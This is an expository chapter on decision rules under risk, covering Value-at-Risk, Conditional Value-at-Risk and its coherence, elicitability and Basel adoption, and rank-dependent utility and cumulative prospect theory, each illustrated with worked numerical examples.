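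Judging by one quantile can lead an agent to leave her largest losses partly uninsured. Suppose that a person's medical bill is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, and that insurers will cover the first L of any bill for a premium equal to their expected payout. Full cover costs 50, and an expected-utility maximiser with a concave u buys it. An agent with α = 10% covers only the first 90, which costs 49.5. This saves her 0.5 if her bill is at most 90, and she ignores the 10% chance that it is higher. Rostek's similar model, based on American prescription-drug insurance, predicts that only agents with α = 0 insure fully at a fair price.

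When members of a group use different values of α, a compromise value can lead the group to reject an option they all prefer. Suppose one committee member uses α = 10%, another uses 50%, and the chair proposes 30%. One project pays 0 with probability 0.2 and 50 otherwise. Another pays 1 with probability 0.4 and 51 otherwise. Both members prefer the second project, but at 30% the first is worth 50 and the second only 1. Nguyen (2026), in *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences*, proved that a committee using a single quantile is guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences only if it adopts the α of one of its members. A weighted average of the members' quantiles avoids this problem, but it depends on the size of the payoffs and so gives up ordinality.

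### Losses beyond the quantile

If B's payoff in state 1 drops from −100 to −1,000, its mean falls from 52 to 7, but its 10% quantile is still 60, so the agent still prefers it to a sure 59. She would also accept losing another million in state 1 for one more unit of money in each of the other states. Anyone whose performance is judged by this quantile therefore has a reason to look for such trades.

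Large gains can be irrelevant too. When C pays 250 in state 4 instead of 50, its 10% quantile stays at 45. Mean minus standard deviation does worse here, because the extra money lowers C's value. A quantile maximiser never ranks a dominated action above the action that dominates it, but she may rank the two equally.

Manski's remedy is to use a sequence of quantiles. The agent compares actions at 10%, then at 1% if they tie, then at 50% if they tie again, and so on. If the sequence has enough quantiles to distinguish any two distributions, she always strictly prefers a lottery to any other that it strictly dominates. She would then prefer the original B to the version that pays −1,000. But the later quantiles only break ties, so she would still choose the worse version of B over A, C or D.

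*Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance* (Chambers, Miller and colleagues, 2025) characterises quantile rules in a way that makes the same weakness easy to see. For any two lotteries, the smallest lottery that dominates both pays the better of the two payoffs at every rank. For B and C, this combined lottery pays 20 in the worst 5% of cases and 60 in the rest. Max-stability requires it to be worth no more than the better of the original two. A quantile maximiser with α = 10% satisfies this requirement, because the combined lottery and B are both worth 60. But the combined lottery removes B's disaster and pays no less than B at any rank, so an agent who cared about the disaster would reject the axiom. Together with min-stability, its mirror image, and two milder conditions, max-stability yields quantile rules in which α may fall as the payoff rises, and Value-at-Risk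 is the case where α is constant.

The same paper describes a variant, benchmark-loss Value-at-Risk, that checks many tail levels and allows a certain loss at each. For example, an agent might value an action at the lower of its 10% payoff quantile and its 1% payoff quantile plus 50. The four actions are then worth 30, −50, 45 and 0, so she picks C. She now takes account of disasters with a probability of more than 1%, but still ignores rarer ones.

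Because α is a sharp cut-off, small changes in probability can also reverse her choices. At α = 10% she prefers B to A. Suppose each action now comes with a 6% chance that she loses 100 instead of getting its usual lottery. The probability of losing 100 is then 6% with A and 10.7% with B, so A is still worth 30 but B is worth −100, and she switches to A. This reversal violates independence. The rule still does not explain Allais's paradox, because she strictly prefers the sure million only if α is below 1%, and the long shot at 5 million only if α is at least 90%. Manski thought it quixotic to expect so simple a model to explain all such puzzles, but de Castro and colleagues found people whose choices it fit better than expected utility did.

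Manski studied a companion rule that fixes a target payoff and maximises the probability of exceeding it. As the economist Kenneth Arrow had noted, this is expected utility with a utility of 1 above the target and 0 otherwise. The rule is therefore linear in beliefs, but the agent still does not care how far she falls below the target.

### Two bonds are worse than one

Suppose an investor has 100 to put into bonds from two companies. Each bond repays the full amount unless its company defaults, in which case she loses 70% of what she put into it. Each company defaults with probability 4%, independently of the other.

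| Holding | Loses nothing | Loses 35 | Loses 70 | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0.96 | – | 0.04 | 0 |
| Half in each | 0.9216 | 0.0768 | 0.0016 | −35 |

With α = 5%, the single bond has no loss at the 5% quantile, because its probability of default is only 4%. If she splits her money between two bonds, the probability of at least one default is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above 5%, so the quantile falls to −35. Splitting leaves her mean loss at 2.8 and cuts the probability of losing 70 from 4% to 0.16%. Every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would split the money, but the quantile maximiser puts it all in one bond.

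Spreading the money equally over a hundred such bonds raises the 5% quantile to −4.9, which is still below zero. The result also depends on α. At 3% the single bond is worth −70 and the split holding −35, so she diversifies. At 10% both are worth 0.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk should have and tested quantile methods against them. In the bond example, the 5% quantile violates one of these properties, subadditivity, which in terms of payoffs requires two holdings together to be worth at least the sum of their separate values. Investing 100 in each bond gives a 5% quantile of −70, although each holding alone has a quantile of 0. This does not happen if the payoffs of all the available holdings are normally distributed. The 5% quantile is then m − 1.64s, a case of mean minus standard deviation, and it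 rewards diversification as that rule does. The payoffs of bonds, insurance policies and other contracts with rare large losses are far from normally distributed.

Rostek replies that the objection assumes an agent who cares about the spread of outcomes, and that quantile maximisation should not be used where spread matters. Diversifying means averaging payoffs, and the average of a good and a poor restaurant meal is undefined if the ratings give only an order. This is a reasonable defence of the rule for ratings, grades and careers, but it does not cover decisions about money, where Value-at-Risk has been used most and where regulators have since moved towards Expected Shortfall.

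The reply is also less convincing for losses beyond the quantile than for diversification. Someone who can only rank outcomes still knows that losing 1,000 is worse than losing 100, but a quantile maximiser ignores this when both losses lie in the tail. By Chambers's theorem, no other rule that satisfies ordinal covariance, weak dominance and continuity can do better. An agent who wants the size of her worst losses to affect her choices must therefore be willing to say how much worse one outcome is than another.

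## Conditional Value-at-Risk: averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional Value-at-Risk, or CVaR, is the average payoff over the worst α share of probability. An agent with α = 10% chooses the action whose worst 10% of cases have the highest average payoff. Unlike a quantile maximiser, she cares how bad those cases are. Banks and regulators call CVaR Expected Shortfall and report it as a loss.

To find it by hand, she lists the payoffs from worst to best and collects probability from the bottom of the list until she has α, using only part of the last payoff's probability if necessary. For action B at α = 10%, state 1 supplies 5% at a payoff of −100, and the other 5% comes from the payoff of 60:

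(0.05 × (−100) + 0.05 × 60) / 0.1 = −20.

In general, CVaR is the average of all the quantiles up to α:

ρ(μ, a) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du,

where q(u) is the u-quantile of the payoff.

| Action | α = 5% | α = 10% | α = 50% | α = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | −100 | −20 | 44 | 52 |
| C | 20 | 32.5 | 45.5 | 47.75 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 24 | 51 |

At α = 10% she picks C. She would pick A if α were below about 8.3%, and B if it were above 57.5%. The rule approaches maximin as α approaches zero, and at α = 100% it ranks options by their mean. If B paid −1,000 in state 1, its CVaR at 10% would fall from −20 to −470, while its 10% quantile would stay at 60.

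### Payoffs that straddle the cut-off

The name suggests a simpler definition, the mean payoff given that the payoff is no higher than the α-quantile. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions but differ when the cut-off splits the probability of a single payoff. B's 10% quantile is 60, and B never pays more than 60, so the simpler definition averages all of B's payoffs and gives 52. It gives 30 for A, 38.75 for C and 0 for D, so the agent would choose B, the only action with a disaster. Averaging only the payoffs below the quantile also fails, because it gives −100 for B, which is the average of the worst 5% rather than the worst 10%.

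Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that the simpler definition can also penalise diversification. Take two bonds that each lose 100 with probability 4% and never default together. With α = 5%, the simpler definition gives −4 for either bond alone but −100 for the pair. The true tail average is −80 for each bond and −100 for the pair, which is better than the separate bonds' total of −160.

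Their definition, which they take from *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, removes the excess probability at the cut-off. If q is the α-quantile of the payoff X,

CVaR = (1/α) × (E[X·1(X ≤ q)] − q × (P(X ≤ q) − α)),

where 1(X ≤ q) is 1 if X is at most q and 0 otherwise. For B this is (52 − 60 × 0.9)/0.1 = −20.

Artzner and colleagues had proposed another remedy, the lowest conditional mean over all events with a probability above α. This measure never penalises diversification, but it depends on how finely one divides the states. For B at α = 10%, it is 20, the mean over states 1 and 2. Splitting state 2 into smaller and smaller pieces lowers it towards −20.

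Sample estimates of CVaR are also more stable than those of VaR. If someone draws repeatedly from B's lottery, the estimated 5% quantile never converges. It is −100 whenever disasters make up slightly more than 5% of the draws so far, and 60 whenever they make up slightly less. The average of the worst 5% of draws does converge, to −100.

### CVaR as an optimisation problem

The mathematicians R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev gave a formula for CVaR that needs no sorting:

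ρ(μ, a) = sup over b of { b − E[(b − X)⁺]/α },

where (b − X)⁺ is the amount by which the payoff falls short of b, or zero if it does not. One can think of b as a sum that the agent spends before she learns the payoff. With α = 10%, each unit of shortfall costs her 10 units, and any surplus is worth nothing. For action C, the calculation is:

| b | Average shortfall | b − 10 × average shortfall |
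|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 45 | 1.25 | 32.5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 27.5 |

Raising b by one unit adds one unit for certain and subtracts 1/α units whenever the payoff is below b. Raising b therefore helps until the probability of a lower payoff reaches α. The best b is the α-quantile, so the calculation also gives the Value-at-Risk, which is 45 for C.

An investor can choose b and her portfolio together. Blier-Wong and colleagues explain that she then maximises an ordinary expected value, which she can estimate by averaging over scenarios, and that the problem reduces to a linear programme.

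The formula also shows how CVaR depends on beliefs. For any fixed b, the expression in braces is linear in μ. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the probabilities of states 1 and 2, the CVaR of C is the highest of three numbers:

20, 45 − 250μ₁ and 50 − 300μ₁ − 50μ₂.

Chen (2026) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* that with a finite number *n* of states, each action's CVaR is the maximum of at most *n* linear functions of the belief. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so the CVaR of a mixture of two beliefs is at most the same mixture of their CVaRs.

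### Coherence

Artzner and colleagues call a measure of risk coherent if it has four properties. For payoffs they are:

- Monotonicity: an action that pays at least as much as another in every state is worth at least as much.
- Translation invariance: adding k to the payoff in every state adds k to the value.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number.
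- Superadditivity: two holdings together are worth at least the sum of their separate values. (For losses this becomes subadditivity.)

| Value of an action | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Superadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst payoff | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Certainty equivalent, exponential utility | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mean − β × standard deviation (β above 0) | no | yes | yes | yes |
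| Value-at-Risk | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With two independent bonds that each default with probability 4%, Value-at-Risk at α = 5% favoured putting all the money in one. CVaR at the same α is −56 for the single bond and −36.1 for the split holding, so an investor who uses CVaR diversifies.

Positive homogeneity is the easiest of the four conditions to question as a requirement on a person's choices. It means that a CVaR agent who can choose what share of a gamble to take will want all of it or none, like an agent who ranks gambles by m − βs. The exponential certainty equivalent fails both homogeneity and superadditivity for a sensible reason. Doubling a risky holding more than doubles the sum an agent with exponential utility would pay to be rid of the risk.

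### A cap on every probability

The coherence properties are close to the axioms from which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their set of beliefs. In *Decision-making under risk*, Ruscitti, Dubey and Laguzzi (2023) adapted those axioms to payoffs. They showed that the value of an action is the lowest mean payoff over some set of beliefs, and that the negative of this value is a coherent measure of risk. These axioms do not determine the set, so they added another that fixes it by specifying which positions the agent finds acceptable.

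For CVaR, μ and α determine the set. It contains every belief Q that multiplies no probability by more than 1/α:

ρ(μ, a) = min Σ Q(ω) x(ω, a), over all beliefs Q with Q(ω) ≤ μ(ω)/α for every ω.

The mean is lowest when Q gives the worst state as much probability as the cap allows, then the next worst, and so on until the total is 1. This mean equals the average over the worst α. For B at α = 10%, the probability of state 1 rises from 5% to 50%, and the mean is 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 60 = −20.

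Superadditivity now follows directly. Let Q be the belief that gives two holdings together their lowest mean. Under Q, the mean of the total is the sum of the two holdings' means, and each of these is at least that holding's own worst mean, so the worst mean of the total is at least the sum of the two worst means.

The table compares this set with those behind the earlier rules, using B as the example.

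| Rule | Beliefs considered | Highest probability of state 1 | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | all | 100% | −100 |
| CVaR, α = 10% | no probability more than 10 times its value under μ | 50% | −20 |
| Mean − SD, β = 1 | within chi-square distance 1 of μ | 27% | 17.1 |
| 90% mean, 10% worst payoff | 0.9μ + 0.1Q, for any Q | 14.5% | 36.8 |

The set of beliefs behind CVaR lies inside one of the sets behind mean minus standard deviation. If r(ω) = Q(ω)/μ(ω), the squared chi-square distance of Q from μ is Σ μ(ω)r(ω)² − 1. Since r never exceeds 1/α and averages 1 under μ, this is at most 1/α − 1. Every belief in CVaR's set is therefore within distance √(1/α − 1) of μ, which is 3 for α = 10%. So an action's CVaR at 10% is never more than three standard deviations below its mean.

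The cap also addresses the problem in Harsanyi's example of the flight to Chicago. Wald's rule forbids the flight however safe it is, and a rule that puts a fixed weight on the worst payoff gives death at least that weight. CVaR at 10% multiplies the probability of a crash by at most 10. With the utilities used earlier, the agent flies if the probability of a crash is below about 6 in a million, a tenth of the limit for an expected-utility maximiser.

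### Tossing a coin between two equally good prospects

Suppose α = 50%. Under one belief, an action pays 0 with probability 0.2 and 100 with probability 0.8. The worst half consists of the whole chance of 0 and 0.3 of the chance of 100, so CVaR is (0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 100)/0.5 = 60. Under another belief, the action pays 60 for certain, and CVaR is again 60. If the agent gives each belief equal weight, the action pays 0 with probability 0.1, 60 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.4. Its CVaR is now

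(0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 60)/0.5 = 48.

If the independence axiom held, the mixture would also be worth 60. CVaR falls because the two lotteries have different tails. The worst half of the first lottery includes payoffs of 100, but the worst half of the mixture includes none, because the sure 60s take their place.

A side bet on the coin can reverse the drop in CVaR. Suppose a coin decides which of the two lotteries she gets, and she pays 20 if she gets the risky one and receives 20 if she gets the sure one. She then has −20 with probability 0.1 and 80 with probability 0.9, which gives a CVaR of (−2 + 32)/0.5 = 60. The bet works because it moves the two lotteries' 50% quantiles, 100 and 60, both to 80.

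Blier-Wong and colleagues require this possibility in Fair-Coin Compensation, one of their axioms for mean-variance rules. They imagine two financial institutions that must each take one of two losses. A coin toss assigns the losses fairly, and a transfer between the institutions should be able to remove any extra risk the toss creates.

Value-at-Risk fails the axiom at every tail level. For example, when α is 10%, a sure 0 is worth 0 and a 15% chance of losing 100 is worth −100, so the average of the two values is −50. But a coin toss between the two options has only a 7.5% chance of the loss, which is below α, so the toss is worth 0 even without a side bet.

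To derive CVaR, they combine this axiom with monotonicity and with the conditions on sure payoffs and spread from their mean-variance result. Positive homogeneity then leaves only weighted averages of the mean and CVaR. To exclude the mean, they require prudence: if a sequence of gambles approaches some gamble, the limit of their values must not exceed that gamble's value. For example, a ticket that pays 1/p with probability p always has a mean of 1, but as p shrinks it becomes almost certain to pay nothing, so prudence requires its value to fall to 0.

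It seems reasonable for a regulator to require prudence of a bank, but for a private agent, prudence means that a sufficiently unlikely prize must be worth almost nothing to her, however large it is. Fair-Coin Compensation is demanding too. It excludes someone who averages the CVaRs at two tail levels to give extra weight to the deepest losses, since each level may require a different side bet.

### Holdings that fail together

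Two other derivations start from concentrated portfolios. *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the axioms that Ruodu Wang and Ričardas Zitikis published in 2021. An event is a shared tail of two holdings if neither pays more inside the event than it does anywhere outside. Under the main axiom, called no reward for concentration, there is some event such that whenever two holdings have it as a shared tail, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. The idea is that a bank should get no credit for diversification if its positions all do badly in the same crisis. Together with monotonicity, prudence and the assumption that only the lottery matters, this axiom singles out CVaR, up to a change of scale.

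The axiom makes the agent indifferent to how losses are arranged inside the tail. Suppose a crisis has a 10% probability and takes one of two equally likely forms, and no bond loses anything outside the crisis. In one pair of bonds, the first bond loses 100 in the first form and the second bond loses 100 in the second form. In another pair, both bonds lose 100 in the first form and nothing in the second. At α = 10%, each bond has a CVaR of −50 and each pair has a CVaR of −100. In a crisis, the first pair always loses exactly 100, while the second loses either 200 or nothing. Every strictly risk-averse expected-utility maximiser therefore prefers the first pair. The CVaR agent is indifferent between them because she is risk-neutral within the tail.

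Han and colleagues object instead that the axiom assumes values can be added, which makes little sense if they only express a ranking. They replace it with concentration aversion, which requires that the total of two holdings not become more attractive when the holdings are rearranged so that their worst outcomes occur in the same particular event, with each holding's distribution unchanged. Because this condition depends only on the ranking, any increasing transformation of the values preserves it. They prove that a value satisfying it can depend only on the mean and CVaR, and that adding monotonicity, translation invariance and prudence leaves only CVaR.

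### Bringing the mean back

At α = 10%, the agent values D at 0, the same as receiving nothing, and would trade it for a sure payment of 1. Raising C's payoff in state 4 from 50 to 250 doesn't change C's value. Like Value-at-Risk, the rule respects dominance only weakly, because gains outside the tail don't affect the value it assigns.

A weighted average of the mean and CVaR fixes this. With equal weights and α = 10%, the four actions are worth 30, 16, 40.1 and 25.5, so the agent still picks C, but raising any of an action's payoffs now raises its value. The weighted average can also account for the common choices in Allais's problem, which CVaR alone cannot. Most people prefer the sure million to the gamble, but prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. CVaR ranks the sure million above the gamble whenever α is below about 90%, but it then ranks the other two options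 equally or puts the 11% chance of 1 million first. If the agent instead gives the mean a weight of 10% and CVaR at α = 10% a weight of 90%, she makes both common choices. In millions, the sure million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.949, while the 10% chance of 5 million is worth 0.05 and the 11% chance of 1 million 0.011.

Practitioners often maximise the mean subject to a limit on CVaR. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (Andrieu, De Lara and Seck, 2009) shows that an agent who does this behaves as if she had a family of utility functions, each with a kink at a reference point, and judged every plan by the lowest expected utility in the family. In the paper's example, an investor divides her money between a safe asset and a French share index. A unit below the reference point counts 6.6 times as much as a unit above it when CVaR covers the worst 5% of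 outcomes, and 22 times as much when it covers the worst 1%. Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 experiments gave a median ratio of 2.25, so a limit that sounds moderate can imply far more aversion to loss than most people show.

### Can anyone check a forecast of CVaR?

A bank's reported CVaR is a forecast, and a regulator may want to know which of two banks forecasts better. The usual method penalizes each forecast once the outcome is known and compares the average penalties. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that this method can rank a less informed forecaster first. In a simulation of 100,000 daily asset values, one forecaster knew the process that generated the values and reported the true mean each day, while another always reported 0.05. The second had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because expected absolute error is lowest when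 a forecaster reports the median. Expected squared error is lowest when a forecaster reports the mean, and by that measure the informed forecaster came first.

A quantity is elicitable if some penalty gives the true value a lower expected penalty than any other report, whatever the distribution. The mean and quantiles are elicitable, but Gneiting proved that CVaR is not. The 0/60/100 example shows why. If a suitable penalty existed for CVaR at α = 50%, a report of 60 would have the lowest expected penalty under each of the two beliefs. The expected penalty under their mixture is the average of those two expected penalties, so 60 would also be the best report for the mixture, but the mixture's CVaR is 48.

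*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) requires elicitability and recommends the median of the worst outcomes instead of their mean. The median of the worst 10% of outcomes is the 5% quantile, so this measure is Value-at-Risk at a lower tail level and still does not reflect the size of the most extreme losses.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015) gave a better reply in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proving that CVaR and Value-at-Risk are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions. This refuted a conjecture that such a result was generally impossible. In the example, the 50% quantile is 100 under the first belief and 60 under the second, so the correct pairs differ and the argument about mixtures no longer applies.

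The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula suggests a penalty that works. Let the forecaster report v for the quantile and c for CVaR, and let y be the payoff that occurs. Define w = v − (v − y)⁺/α and set the penalty at

exp(c) × (c − 1 − w).

Since exp(c) is positive, the best v maximizes the mean of w. By the formula, this v is the quantile, and the mean of w is then CVaR. Differentiating the expected penalty with respect to c shows that the best c equals that mean.

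*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) accepts that the argument against CVaR has "fallen by the wayside". Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, turned the result into a practical test. A traditional backtest checks whether a bank's figures are correct, whereas Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting propose using a standard statistical test to compare the average joint penalties of competing forecasts.

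Anyone who wants a single elicitable number can use the expectile instead of Value-at-Risk. The expectile is the value z at which the average shortfall below z, multiplied by a fixed factor, equals the average excess above z. With a factor of nine, the four actions have expectiles of 30, 8.6, 39.8 and 19.6, so C again ranks first. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (2026) cites Johanna Ziegel's result that expectiles are the only measures that are coherent, elicitable and dependent only on the lottery. But they are harder to explain than a tail average, and elicitability matters little to an agent who only wants to choose an action.

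### Robustness

*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) reports an objection to CVaR from Rama Cont and colleagues, who found that adding a single observation to historical data changes a CVaR estimate more than a Value-at-Risk estimate. With 250 daily results and α = 2.5%, only about six days enter the average, so one extreme day can change it a lot. Steven Kou, Xianhua Peng and Chris Heyde likewise argued for using the median of the tail instead of the mean because it is more robust.

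Part of this sensitivity is deliberate, because CVaR is meant to reflect the size of extreme losses. Whether CVaR is robust also depends on what counts as a small change in a distribution. If moving a tiny probability from −100 to −1,000,000 is a small change, CVaR is not robust. The Wasserstein distance depends on both how much probability moves and how far, and changes that are small by this measure have small effects on CVaR.

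The comparison reverses when an agent uses the measure to choose. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, found that in many simple problems the choice that is best by Value-at-Risk is not robust to small errors in the model, while the choice that is best by CVaR generally is. An agent who optimises Value-at-Risk looks for actions like B, whose disaster is just too improbable to affect the measure. Suppose α is 10%, and the agent estimates the probability of B's disaster at 9.9% when it is really 10.1%. Correcting the error lowers B's Value-at-Risk from 60 to −100. It lowers B's CVaR only from −98.4 to −100, so an agent using CVaR would have avoided B even with the wrong estimate.

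Estimating CVaR can undo some of its advantages. Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues (2025), in *Coherent estimation of risk measures*, showed that an estimator of a coherent measure need not itself be coherent. A bank's estimated Expected Shortfall can therefore penalise diversification even though the true value never does.

### From 99% Value-at-Risk to 97.5% Expected Shortfall

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, chose Expected Shortfall when it revised its rules on trading risk. Banks that use their own models had been measuring market risk by Value-at-Risk at 99% confidence, a tail level of 1%. The committee's *Internal models approach* requires them to compute Expected Shortfall at 97.5%, a tail level of 2.5%, every day for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses the approach.

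Replacing Value-at-Risk at 99% with Expected Shortfall at 97.5% makes almost no difference for normally distributed payoffs. The 1% quantile lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, and the average of the worst 2.5% of payoffs lies 2.34 below it. The change matters for positions with rare large losses. A position that loses 100 with probability 0.8% and otherwise breaks even has a Value-at-Risk of zero at 99% but an Expected Shortfall of 32 at 97.5%.

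The current version of the Basel text took effect on 1 January 2023, but the committee's standards bind banks only where national authorities have adopted them. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes adoption of the wider package in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States as fragmented.

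## Rank-dependent utility and prospect theory

CVaR does not depend on an action's best outcomes, but many people would choose action D solely for its 5% chance of the best outcome, 420. Kahneman and Tversky wanted one theory to describe both this kind of choice and cautious choices, so they gave each outcome a weight that can differ from its probability. The first version of their theory could rank a dominated action above the one that dominates it. Correcting this flaw led to a family of rules that includes maximin, Value-at-Risk and CVaR.

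### Gains, losses and decision weights

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then choosing between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000. Of these, 84% chose the sure 500. Another 68 people imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% took the gamble. Both groups faced the same final amounts, 1,500 for certain or a coin toss between 1,000 and 2,000, so an agent who cares only about final wealth would choose the same way in both cases.

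Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people assign value to changes from a reference point, usually their current wealth. In their theory, a person edits the options before evaluating them. She codes outcomes as gains or losses, merges identical outcomes and drops whatever the options have in common, such as the initial gift in the example.

In prospect theory, the decision maker values outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, using a value function v that is zero at that point. The difference between gaining 100 and gaining 200 seems larger to her than the difference between gaining 1,100 and gaining 1,200, and the same goes for losses. This diminishing sensitivity makes v concave for gains and convex for losses. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, which Kahneman and Tversky later called loss aversion. Loss aversion explains why most people dislike an even chance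 of winning or losing the same sum.

A decision weight π(p) takes the place of each probability p. If a gamble pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing, its value is

π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y).

The weights are higher than small probabilities and lower than larger ones, and they change fastest near impossibility and certainty. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate this with an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which someone forced to play Russian roulette can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people feel they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although each removal lowers the probability of death by the same amount, one sixth.

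A decision weight measures how much an outcome counts in evaluating a gamble, not how likely the person thinks it is. Someone who knows that a coin is fair, and is indifferent between betting on heads and on tails, may still give winning a weight below one half.

### Why separate weights violate dominance

Suppose v(x) = x, and probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50% have weights of 0.186, 0.261 and 0.421, which come from a curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted later. A coin toss between 100 and 101 is then worth 0.421 × 201, or about 84.6. This is less than a sure 100 because the toss's two weights add up to only 0.84.

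Kahneman and Tversky avoided this case with a special rule for gambles that always pay at least some positive amount. The agent counts the guaranteed 100 in full and applies the weight only to the extra 1, which gives 100.4. But the rule does not help when a gamble can pay nothing. A ticket with a 10% chance of 100 and a separate 10% chance of 99 is worth 0.1863 × 199, or about 37.1. If the 99 rises to 100, the two chances merge into a 20% chance of 100, which is worth only 26.1.

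In *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, Wakker (1989) draws each outcome as a column whose height is the payoff and whose width is the weight. As one payoff changes gradually, so does the total area, until two columns reach the same height. They then merge into one column whose width differs from their combined width, so the area jumps.

Choosing a different curve for π does not avoid the problem. Suppose a little probability moves from y to a slightly larger payoff x. Dominance requires the value to rise, however close the two payoffs are, so the weight gained at x must be at least as large as the weight lost at y. Kahneman and Tversky showed that this holds at all probabilities only if π is essentially a straight line.

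Kahneman and Tversky replied that people notice dominated options while editing and reject them. That stops people from directly violating dominance but allows their preferences to form a cycle. The agent prefers the ticket to a sure 30 and a sure 30 to the 20% chance of 100, but she chooses the 20% chance over the ticket. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that the theory predicts such cycles, and expected people to correct them only when they noticed them.

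### Weights that depend on rank

The economist John Quiggin found a better solution, which he published as *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982). He applied the weighting function to the probability of getting at least a given payoff, instead of to the probability of each payoff separately. With payoffs ordered from worst to best, x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, the value of an action is

ρ(μ, a) = Σ u(xᵢ) [w(P(xᵢ or better)) − w(P(better than xᵢ))],

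where w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The weight of a payoff is the amount by which it raises w. The weights therefore always add up to 1, and each depends on the payoff's rank as well as its probability. In the ticket example, the 100 has a weight of 0.186, and the 99 has 0.261 − 0.186 = 0.074 before rounding. The ticket is worth 26.0, and raising the 99 to 100 increases its value to 26.1.

Rearranging the sum shows why dominance is now safe:

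ρ(μ, a) = u(x₁) + Σ w(P(xᵢ or better)) [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summed from i = 2.

The agent starts with the utility of the worst payoff and adds each further step up, multiplied by the weight of the probability of getting that far. A lottery that dominates another has at least as high a probability of reaching every level, so its value cannot be lower. (Quiggin and Wakker (1994), in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, found that Quiggin's original axioms needed a minor change to yield a correct result.)

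If u(x) = x, the shape of w alone determines the rule, and several rules from earlier sections are special cases.

| Rule | w(p) for p between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Mean | p |
| Maximin | 0 |
| Hurwicz, optimism h | h |
| Value-at-Risk | 0 below 1 − α, and 1 from there on |
| CVaR | 0 up to 1 − α, then a straight line up to 1 |

For CVaR at α = 10%, w is zero up to a kink at 0.9. Action C pays at least 45 with probability 0.95 and at least 50 with probability 0.8, and w(0.95) = 0.5 and w(0.8) = 0. Its value is therefore 20 + 0.5 × 25 = 32.5, which equals the average of its worst 10%. The table omits mean minus standard deviation because no increasing w can reproduce its violations of dominance.

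One could also start from the worst payoff and weight the probability of getting each payoff or less. Wakker points out that this describes the same choices if the weighting function is 1 − w(1 − p). For CVaR, this function rises linearly from 0 to 1 as p goes from 0 to α, then stays at 1.

Rank-dependent utility with a linear u is Yaari's dual theory, in which independence applies to mixtures of payments. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories*, state the axiom in terms of quantiles. If an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B, she must still prefer A after both are averaged with a third lottery rank by rank, the worst tenth of one with the worst tenth of the other, and so on. She then values a lottery at a weighted average of its quantiles, with weights that do not depend on the payoffs.

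Under expected utility, an agent who prefers the mean of any gamble to the gamble itself also welcomes any partial reduction in risk. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński show that the first attitude does not imply the second in the dual theory. There, she always prefers the mean if w(p) never exceeds p, but she welcomes every partial reduction only if w is convex, as it is for CVaR.

### Cumulative prospect theory

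Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, combined Quiggin's weights with their own value function. They calculated the weights of gains from the best outcome downwards and the weights of losses from the worst outcome upwards, using different functions w⁺ and w⁻:

ρ(μ, a) = Σ v(xᵢ) [w⁺(P(xᵢ or better)) − w⁺(P(better than xᵢ))], over gains,
plus Σ v(xᵢ) [w⁻(P(xᵢ or worse)) − w⁻(P(worse than xᵢ))], over losses.

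Their value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses,

and their weighting function for gains is

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

The function for losses has the same form, with 0.69 in place of 0.61. These numbers are medians of separate estimates for 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure sums in three one-hour sessions.

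The table applies the theory to the four actions with a reference point of zero.

| Action | Payoffs, with decision weights | Value | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 (1) | 19.9 | 30.0 |
| B | −100 (0.111), 60 (0.793) | 14.7 | 21.2 |
| C | 20 (0.207), 45 (0.186), 50 (0.607) | 27.2 | 42.6 |
| D | 0 (0.393), 40 (0.476), 420 (0.132) | 39.0 | 64.3 |

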